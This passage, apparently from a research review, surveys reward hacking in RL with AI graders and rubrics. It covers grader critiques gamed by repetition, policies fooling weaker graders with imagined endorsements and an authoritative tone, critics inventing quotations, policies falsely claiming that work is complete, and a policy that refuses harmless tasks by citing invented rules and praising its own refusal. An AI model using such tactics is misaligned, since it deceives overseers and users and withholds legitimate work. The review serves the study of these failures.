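A right verdict earns a bonus of 0.6 if the prediction is 1.6, and no bonus if the prediction is below 1. A wrong verdict earns 0, whatever the model predicts.

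The third step matters because the grader's critiques change during training. When the researchers trained the meta reward model only once, at the start, its accuracy gradually declined. With continual updates it stayed accurate, and the grader did about as well as one trained with human critiques for all its data. The method made each training step 26 percent slower for the 7-billion-parameter grader and 17 percent slower for a 32-billion-parameter one.

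### Gaming the check on reasons

A reward for reasons is another proxy, and the RM-NLHF graders learned to exploit it. The first version of the reward used recall alone, so the grader wrote far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. If a human makes two points and the grader makes eight, including those two, recall is 100 percent. Precision is only 25 percent, so F1 is 0.4, and a grader scored on F1 gets no bonus.

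F1 solved the problem only temporarily. With longer training, the grader began to repeat identical critiques, and its output became extremely long. Its critique reward rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. Repetition can raise precision if the matching model counts every copy as another match. The researchers then told the matching model to look for repeated arguments first.

They caught both problems because the reward moved in a different direction from the benchmark results or the verdict reward. A subtler exploit, such as vague wording that the matching model accepts too readily, might not produce such a visible difference.

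### Checking whether the faults are real

Mathematical proofs allow a different check, which does not need a human critique to compare against. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its reward depended on how close its score s′ was to an expert's score s:

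score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing step, the grader could earn the full reward by giving 0.5 and complaining about an error that does not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification. Mathematical experts rated a sample of the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model on those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward then became

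format reward × score reward × meta-verification score

An invented fault can now reduce the reward to 0 even if the score is exactly right. The meta-verifier only has to check the faults the grader reports, which is easier than finding faults itself. It can also accept a real fault that no human mentioned, whereas a comparison with a human critique would count that fault as a mismatch.

The average quality of the grader's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier that the grader had trained to satisfy also measured that quality, so some of the gain could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Experts examined the finished system's proofs and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. That result shows the whole system works well but does not isolate the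 contribution of meta-verification.

The researchers used the same principle when the model assessed its own proofs. The proof counts for 76 percent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 percent. A model that writes a worthless proof can still receive a reward of 0.24 if it describes the proof's faults accurately, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

This approach depends on faults that another model can confirm. A model can check whether a proof is missing a case, but a complaint that a poem's ending feels unearned is much harder to verify. Many of the tasks that need AI graders are more like judging a poem than checking a proof.

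### A comparison by another team

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, retrained earlier methods on the same base models, and most of the reported gains in verdict accuracy disappeared. Their training data had 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
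| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Wang and colleagues' product | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the product reward, which needs human reasons and so used only the 12,000 pairs that had them. It matched outcome-only training with a fifth of the data, which is a reasonable result. RM-NLHF used all the data and still gained almost nothing. The comparison also used different models from the original experiments, and each method made only one pass through its data. Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing best.

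EnGRICH turns human critiques into a checklist. One model learns from the critiques to write the key points that a good grading should cover, and a second marks each point as correctly covered (m points), missing (u) or wrong (e). The bonus for a right verdict is proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points covered, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. A wrong statement lowers the score more than an omission does. When every grading of a question reaches the wrong verdict, the system shows the grader one of its failed critiques, with the missing and wrong points marked, and lets it try again without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the grader learns from that attempt.

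Removing the bonus for reasons while keeping the second attempts lowered the Gemma grader's average accuracy from 70.3 to 68.2 percent. It also raised the share of the grader's correct verdicts that had unreliable critiques from 17.1 to 25.8 percent. These results support the claim that rewarding reasons helps, though how much it helps seems to depend on the method.

The results for policies follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each Gemma grader and tested the policies on creative writing. The policy trained with the outcome-only grader scored 19.2 percent, compared with 18.9 for the product, 19.7 for RM-NLHF and 21.4 for EnGRICH.

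### Limits of learning from reference reasons

Human-written reasons are expensive to collect, and they reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them. The RM-NLHF team warns that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with different preferences. Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can replace human annotators yet, because even the best models miss more than half of the experts' reasons.

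R-Align relies on such a replacement for most of its data. Where a dataset had only labels, Gemini 3 Pro received the correct label and wrote a reason for it. Like DeepSeek's hinted gradings, these reasons may miss what made the answer better, and training then teaches the grader to reproduce them.

In R-Align's tests, Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether a grader's reasons matched the references. Its own reasons failed to match in 5.6 percent of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7 percent for the next-best model, GPT-5 with extended thinking. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but argue that strong models' low failure rates show that they converge on the same reasons. The rates could also be low partly because these models write and reason like Gemini. During training, GPT-OSS-120B judged the matches instead because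 Gemini was too expensive.

None of these rewards requires the grader to state its real reasons. A grader that picks the longer answer but writes the reasons an expert would give earns the full reward whenever the longer answer is better.

The gains in verdict accuracy are some evidence that the better reasons affect the verdict. But a human critique contains much more information than a label does, so training on critiques could improve the grader's judgment without making its verdict depend on what it writes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by editing the critiques of an outcome-only grader and a joint-reward grader, then asking each for its verdict again. If the joint reward makes the verdict depend on the reasons, the joint-reward grader should change its verdict more often than the outcome-only grader when an edit removes the decisive fault.

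## Answers trained against a grader: higher scores, lower accuracy

Developers usually train the grader first, then hold it fixed while reinforcement learning changes the policy. In several 2026 experiments, researchers independently checked the policy's answers during training and found that scores could keep rising after the answers had stopped improving.

None of these experiments asked the grader to write its own criteria before scoring. Some graders received criteria from people or from another model, some reasoned before giving a verdict, and some only gave a score. The results are still relevant, because a grader that writes its own criteria can also mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one. But they do not show how much writing the criteria would help.

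### How the reward can rise as accuracy falls

In an invented example, a policy can answer mathematics questions in two styles. Its plain answers are correct 70 percent of the time. Answers in the other style add a confident statement that the policy has checked its work, and 60 percent of them are correct. The grader passes 90 percent of the correct plain answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. With the confident statement, it passes 95 percent of the correct answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The table shows 100 answers in each style.

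| | Plain | Self-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 63 | 57 |
| Correct, fails | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong, passes | 6 | 24 |
| Wrong, fails | 24 | 16 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Answer accuracy (%) | 70 | 60 |
| Verdict accuracy (%) | 87 | 73 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Self-checked answers get a higher average reward than plain ones, so GRPO will make them more common, even though fewer of them are correct. The whole increase comes from wrong answers that pass, whose contribution to the average reward rises from 0.06 in the plain style to 0.24 in the self-checked. The contribution of correct answers falls from 0.63 to 0.57.

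The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in the last row measures how well the verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct answers that pass, TN the wrong answers that fail, FP the wrong answers that pass and FN the correct answers that fail. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

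The Matthews correlation coefficient for the plain answers is (63 × 24 − 6 × 7) / √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31), or about 0.69. For the self-checked answers, it is (57 × 16 − 24 × 3) / √(81 × 60 × 40 × 19), or about 0.44. The grader is the same in both columns, but its verdicts get worse because the policy now produces answers that the grader misjudges more often.

Self-checked answers get an average reward above 0.69 as long as the grader passes more than 30 percent of the wrong ones, because 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69. With the pass rates in the example, their accuracy could fall to about 26 percent before their average reward dropped back to 0.69.

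### A grader weaker than the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked the same quantities during real training at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a policy model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a smaller grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The questions came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

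The grader read the question and the policy's written solution, reasoned about them, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times for each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts that called the answer correct. Its instructions contained a few principles, such as ignoring persuasive language and rejecting advanced results stated without proof, but it wrote no criteria of its own. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

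The grader was deliberately weak, because developers may use one generation of models to train the next. It got 66.7 percent of the held-out problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

With this grader as the only source of reward, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The grader's MCC fell steadily. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of solutions contained remarks written as if by the grader or an opponent, and nearly all did by the 60 percent mark. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. These tactics worked despite the instruction to ignore persuasive language.

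In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be waiting, giving 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any later point. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all subsets is 704. The policy's solution also included several imagined endorsements of its own logic. The grader retraced the argument, accepted the assumption about letter 9 and passed the answer.

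The grader's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and its checks became more superficial. Its parameters never changed, so the answers it was reading must have caused this. If a grader writes its criteria after reading the answer, as DeepSeek-GRM does, the answer could influence the criteria too.

Two simpler changes made the problem worse. The policy learned to game the grader faster when the grader had to choose the better of two solutions. Requiring the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and fall faster.

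Training on a fifth of the questions also sped up the gaming. In that experiment, learning to satisfy the grader carried over to new questions better than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy may be able to exploit the same weakness in a grader on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. If so, a few questions on which the grader is easy to fool could affect the policy's behavior on all the others.

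### Adding an opponent

To help the grader, the DeepMind team then trained the same policy to write both solutions and short critiques arguing that a solution is wrong. The grader reads the solution and the critique before deciding. If six of its eight verdicts favor the solution, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. This is a simple form of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models.

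With a critic, the grader's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6 |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training against the grader alone and training against the true answers. Stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

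The paper gives a 99.87 percent probability that debate reaches the higher peak. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The comparison rests on three training runs with the grader alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The debate runs also had a learning rate four times lower and used only about half of each batch to train the solutions. Slower training would delay a decline in accuracy even if the critic did nothing, so it may explain some of the stability, but it is less likely to explain the higher peak.

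The critic can game the grader too. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every question, because the grader favored long arguments. The researchers solved this by penalizing critiques that went over 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic will learn to exploit the grader unless something restrains it. However, 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

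When the prompt conflicted with the reward, training favored the reward. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with a solution lowered its reward. It learned to point out steps the solution had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Similarly, when the prompt told the policy to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, training still brought its accuracy to a similar peak.

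The researchers weakened the grader further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations from the solutions, and the grader often accepted them. When the solution's author could reply to the critique, accuracy rose nearly to the level of the stronger grader with a single critique, but the replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations. Accuracy improved while the arguments became less honest, so written reasons, whether good or bad, can be a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

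Knowing the truth is not enough for a critic either. In a further test, the team trained critics with the true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned reasonably well, but one that had to convince the grader of the right verdict improved slowly. The grader's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its initial verdict may have been too hard to change.

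Wells and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kenton and colleagues, had a less encouraging result in a similar experiment. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic exploited the grader with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the design. Wells's policy could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. The DeepMind critics behaved similarly before they had a word limit, so both studies support the view that critics need constraints. It is unclear whether a word limit would be enough in other settings, especially those with no final answer to settle the dispute.

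### A few true answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a grader that wrote nothing. The grader received a question, a solution and the query "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Base (an open model with 4 billion parameters), graded its own solutions to grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. Its accuracy rose from roughly 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

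The researchers then continued training far beyond that point, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and contained empty justifications, such as calling the answer "the only logical conclusion". Rentschler and Roberts found these phrases by reading the outputs. They did not score the justifications, so the experiment does not show how common or convincing they were.

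Averaging the rewards from a panel of four models (the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) made the reward rise more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found formulas that most of the panel accepted, which suggests that the four models shared some weaknesses.

Giving the grader the correct answers to a small share of the questions worked much better. The researchers put these answers in the grader's prompt, so the grader only had to compare. Accuracy stayed stable through the longer training when 10 percent of questions came with answers, and slipped only slightly when 1 percent did. Each update used 96 questions, so 1 percent is about one question per update.

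The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few questions with known answers were enough. A policy that raises the probability of "yes" from 90 to 99 percent gains about 0.1 in reward. If the grader detects that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall from 90 to 1 percent, lowering the reward by 4.5. Unlike standard GRPO, the method also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the large penalty keeps its full size. One question with a known answer could therefore outweigh many successful bluffs. A grader that gives scores from 1 to 10 would penalise a bluff less heavily, and might need more known answers.

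The experiment used small models and short problems with whole-number answers. For essays or medical advice, the nearest equivalent would be a small set of expert scores, which the researchers did not test.

The researchers tested the wording of the grader's question. During training, the prompt gave the policy the correct answer along with the problem, but in the later test it gave a random wrong answer instead. Policies rewarded for correct answers, whether by the grader or by true labels, tended to write solutions that justified the wrong answer, which shows that such a reward can teach a policy to justify whatever answer it receives. The researchers then asked the grader whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. The policy trained with this question solved more than 80 percent of the test problems despite the misleading answer.

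### When the reference grader fails too

When a task has no true answers, researchers usually rely on a reference grader, a stronger model that evaluates the policy but does not train it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this check can be trusted. The team, from Meta and Yale, is separate from the one behind DeepSeek-GRM. The researchers used 0-to-9 scores from their reference grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller graders based on Qwen3. They then trained policies against the smaller graders on general instructions.

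Most of the policies trained against graders that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those graders, while their scores from the reference grader rose at first and then fell. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

The researchers then gave the largest of these graders a rubric for each instruction, written by the stronger reference grader. The grader applied the rubrics without reasoning. They made it more accurate, but policies still learned to game it. This is the study's most direct evidence about stated criteria.

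Graders that reasoned first appeared to do much better. Policies trained against them scored well with the reference grader too, and those scores climbed steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. Both graders gave such answers high scores. The reference grader still failed to detect this specific pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

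The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing portion of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard general prompts. A second policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared answers in pairs, used a similar trick to score 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts.

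The next table shows how closely each pointwise grader agreed with the reference grader on ordinary answers. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Training grader | Agreement | Reference scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference grader | 85.9 | Climb to high values |
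| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference grader | 89.3 | Climb to high values |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |

The 4B reasoning grader agreed with the reference grader less than the 14B grader with rubrics did, but policies trained against it scored far higher with the reference grader. This suggests, as R-Align's experiments also did, that a grader's results on a fixed set of answers are a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8B grader that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer was easier to game than one that wrote about 200, and the reference grader scored the policies from both lower than those from a version that wrote almost 1,000.

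Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning grader must learn from the reference grader's reasoning to be effective. The same evidence also fits a less favorable explanation. A grader that imitates the reference grader's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to exploit one will exploit both. Graders that learned to reason by reinforcement alone may have had different blind spots, and the reference grader could catch policies that exploited them. The experiment did not test this explanation or measure how many answers were correct, but a policy that refuses to write a harmless essay has clearly failed, regardless of its score.

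### Claims in place of content

A policy can also praise its own work without refusing the task. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavior in a policy trained on science questions with rubrics. The grader, Qwen3-32B, received the criteria and returned only "true" or "false" for each one. In one question, the policy had to derive a formula from statistical physics. It claimed in its answer that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria. This answer received full marks, while one from a different policy that wrote out actual formulas received 0.648 out of 1.

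After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or 75.2 percent. The researchers had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

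| Stage | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| Second grading | 0.4224 |
| After the check on quotations | 0.4040 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. Almost all of the drop came from the new instructions rather than the check on quotations. The grader could evidently detect that the content was missing but had not been checking for evidence. The researchers applied the new instructions only to finished answers, so the result doesn't show that they would make a safe reward. A policy trained against the stricter grader could learn to get around it.

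The original scores had also stopped being useful for training in 41.2 percent of the groups, where all eight answers received full marks, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from.

The claims may have started before reinforcement learning. The policy had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. Some of those answers may have included claims of success, and reinforcement learning then made the claims more common because the grader rewarded them. Wang and colleagues propose instead that the policy write its own answer while the larger model supplies the probabilities for each next token. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7 percent of answers from a policy trained this way, and the second grading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

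Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not fix the original method. In another run without that instruction, the policy began to write outlines instead of answers, with points such as "provide a quantitative example". Its score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 on a second grading.

The severity of the damage varies between comparisons. On a separate set of science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded 7-billion-parameter policies under similar instructions against empty claims. The policy trained by imitation and reinforcement scored 0.815, close to the proposed method's 0.829. The fall from 0.83 to 0.40 shows how wrong a rubric score can be but doesn't establish the typical error. The second grading also checked only whether the answers contained the required content, so the study does not give a rate of correct answers.

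### Planting a bias on purpose

With a real grader, researchers rarely know in advance which weakness a policy will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by adding a known one. In its test environment, CHERRL, one grader scores each answer by a given rubric. A second grader looks for a chosen feature, and the policy receives a bonus if the feature is present:

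reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions separately, with a bonus for one feature at a time. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its rubric score then stagnated or fell while its total reward rose. The model did not learn to use blessing phrases in the instruction tasks or the fixed format in the health tasks, perhaps because it hardly ever produced them by chance.

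The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed a threshold. It ranged from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this association by comparing the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. If half of the successful answers and a quarter of the others contain a feature, the odds are 1 and 1/3, and the odds ratio is 3. In the instruction tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the particular words, which the policy began to exploit at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it began to exploit at step 478. Training rewards good answers anyway, so a feature that comes with them spreads before the policy has learned anything about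 the bonus. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but their order fits this explanation well.

Most features spread quickly after the start, with the share of affected answers rising by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly in the instruction tasks. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and the other three in at least 95 percent. A policy's limits can thus slow gaming, which suggests that a more capable policy would exploit a complicated weakness sooner.

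The finished policies also did worse on separate benchmarks. The table shows their scores on an instruction-following test and on HealthBench, with each policy tested on the benchmark that matches its training tasks.

| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
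| Fixed format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests and left the policy worse than before training. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, would have missed this damage, because the self-praising policy from the instruction tasks scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the unbiased policy. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's grader rewards some of the same features.

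A planted bias is simpler than a real one. It adds a fixed bonus to the score for a feature that another model can recognise, whereas a real grader's preferences are mixed together and may depend on the question. So the experiments are better evidence about how gaming spreads than about how often it happens in practice.

### Whether the justifications improved

All of these policies raised their scores, many of them with text that supports the answer, such as claims of checking, endorsements and appeals to logic. None of the studies directly measured whether the policies' justifications improved as their accuracy fell. Kenton's team measured whether final answers were correct and described the solutions from samples. Rentschler and Roberts read outputs, the Meta and Yale team inspected 100 of them, and the other two studies counted particular phrases or features. Researchers could test this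 directly by asking people, at several points in training, to rate how well justified each answer seems without knowing whether it is correct. They could then compare those ratings with accuracy and with an expert's judgment of whether the reasoning is valid.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback, where people's judgments supply the reward, can lead to answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Training can therefore reward persuasiveness even when the graders are people.

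The closest measurement with an AI grader comes from Wahi, and it involved no reinforcement learning. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another, which reviewed contract clauses for violations. The grader wrote no criteria, but compared the reviewing model's rationale with a human's and passed it if the two seemed equivalent. It gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the rewriting model exploited this by changing the instructions so that every rationale began with a fixed preamble full of those terms.

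The share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the reviewer's decisions and its precision in finding violations did not change. This result shows only half of the pattern, higher scores without lower accuracy. The grader itself decided which rationales passed, and the added terms made no rationale more accurate.

The contract-compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1 percent can only be 3 out of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0 percent, so the two rates probably cover different cases. The direction of the change is still hard to dismiss, because the optimising model found vocabulary that raised the grader's scores without any hint that such vocabulary existed.

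## Criteria applied wrongly and criteria left out

The fixed preamble in Wahi's contract test worked by misleading the grader. A policy can also earn an undeserved score without misleading the grader, if the criteria omit something that matters. A more careful grader fixes only the first problem, because it stops crediting criteria that an answer fails to meet but still can't enforce criteria that are missing.

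### An answer that meets every criterion

A rubric reward is usually a weighted average. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should do, and criteria with negative weights describe what it should avoid:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Negative weights count here without their minus sign, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

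In an invented example, a user asks how to treat a small burn. The rubric gives 5 points for cooling the burn under running water, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor, and 1 each for mentioning pain relief and covering the burn. A long answer meets all four criteria but also includes the false claims that butter speeds up healing and that it is best to burst blisters. It scores 10/10. A short, correct answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8/10. The grader has applied every criterion correctly, but GRPO will still favor the answer with the false claims.

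A criterion against harmful advice would help if its weight were large enough. If its weight is w, the long answer scores 10/(10 + w) and the short one scores (8 + w)/(10 + w). The short answer scores higher only when w is greater than 2, the combined weight of the two minor points it left out.

The grader could also misapply a sound rubric. If the first criterion asked for 20 minutes of cooling and the grader credited an answer that only said "cool the burn", the reward would be too high.

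### Counting wrongly credited criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that separate these two problems. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which stayed the same throughout training. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection.

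The researchers trained one policy in each field with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference grader was a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its score and the training score came from how the graders applied the criteria.

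Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the grader newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30 percent.

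| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science (%) | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| Exploitation rate during training, medical (%) | rose from 39 to 65 | 15 to 21 |
| Exploitation rate during training, science (%) | rose from 63 to 75 | 19 to 28 |

With the weak grader, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were not real. The rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions, so larger policies had the problem too. With the strong grader, the rate did not trend upward.

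The rise in mistaken credits is more informative than their level, because a noisy grader credits some criteria by mistake even if the policy learns nothing. Once real progress slows, such mistakes also make up a larger share of the new credits, but noise alone would not explain why the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. On HealthBench, the score of the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25 percent of the earlier gain, but its table gives 19 percent. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

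Some of the 15 to 21 percent may be the panel's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes such mistakes less likely.

### Three kinds of mistake

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples below are invented answers to one of the medical criteria, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

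| Mistake | Share (%) | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | It compares the two increases but leaves out hemodilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | It says that blood becomes thinner, and the grader infers the comparison |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4 | It says that pregnancy changes the blood |

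The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion the answer only partly met, even though the grader's instructions said to reject a criterion unless the answer met all of it. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help graders of any strength, though the researchers did not test this.

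### What a better grader did not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared, on 500 questions, the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy improved and where it got worse.

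| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. By the end of training, the policy met 42.5 percent of the criteria for required content, up from 27.6 percent, while its score on avoiding unwanted content fell slightly. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

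Longer answers had more false claims, mostly because they made more claims overall. When the policy met more of the content criteria on a given question, the number of false claims tended to rise (correlation 0.20), while the share of claims that were false did not change (−0.01). A reader who acts on medical advice is still worse off with four false claims than with two, even if the longer answer has twice as many true ones.

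The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline, because they required the models to count false claims, rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, and score conciseness separately. A judge with other priorities might have valued the extra detail more. The result also comes from a single training run per condition. However, all three judges found the same losses in correctness, conciseness and relevance, and the policies in all four conditions lost to the original model in GPT-5.4's overall judgment. The strong grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

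### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable the policy makes those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

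gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

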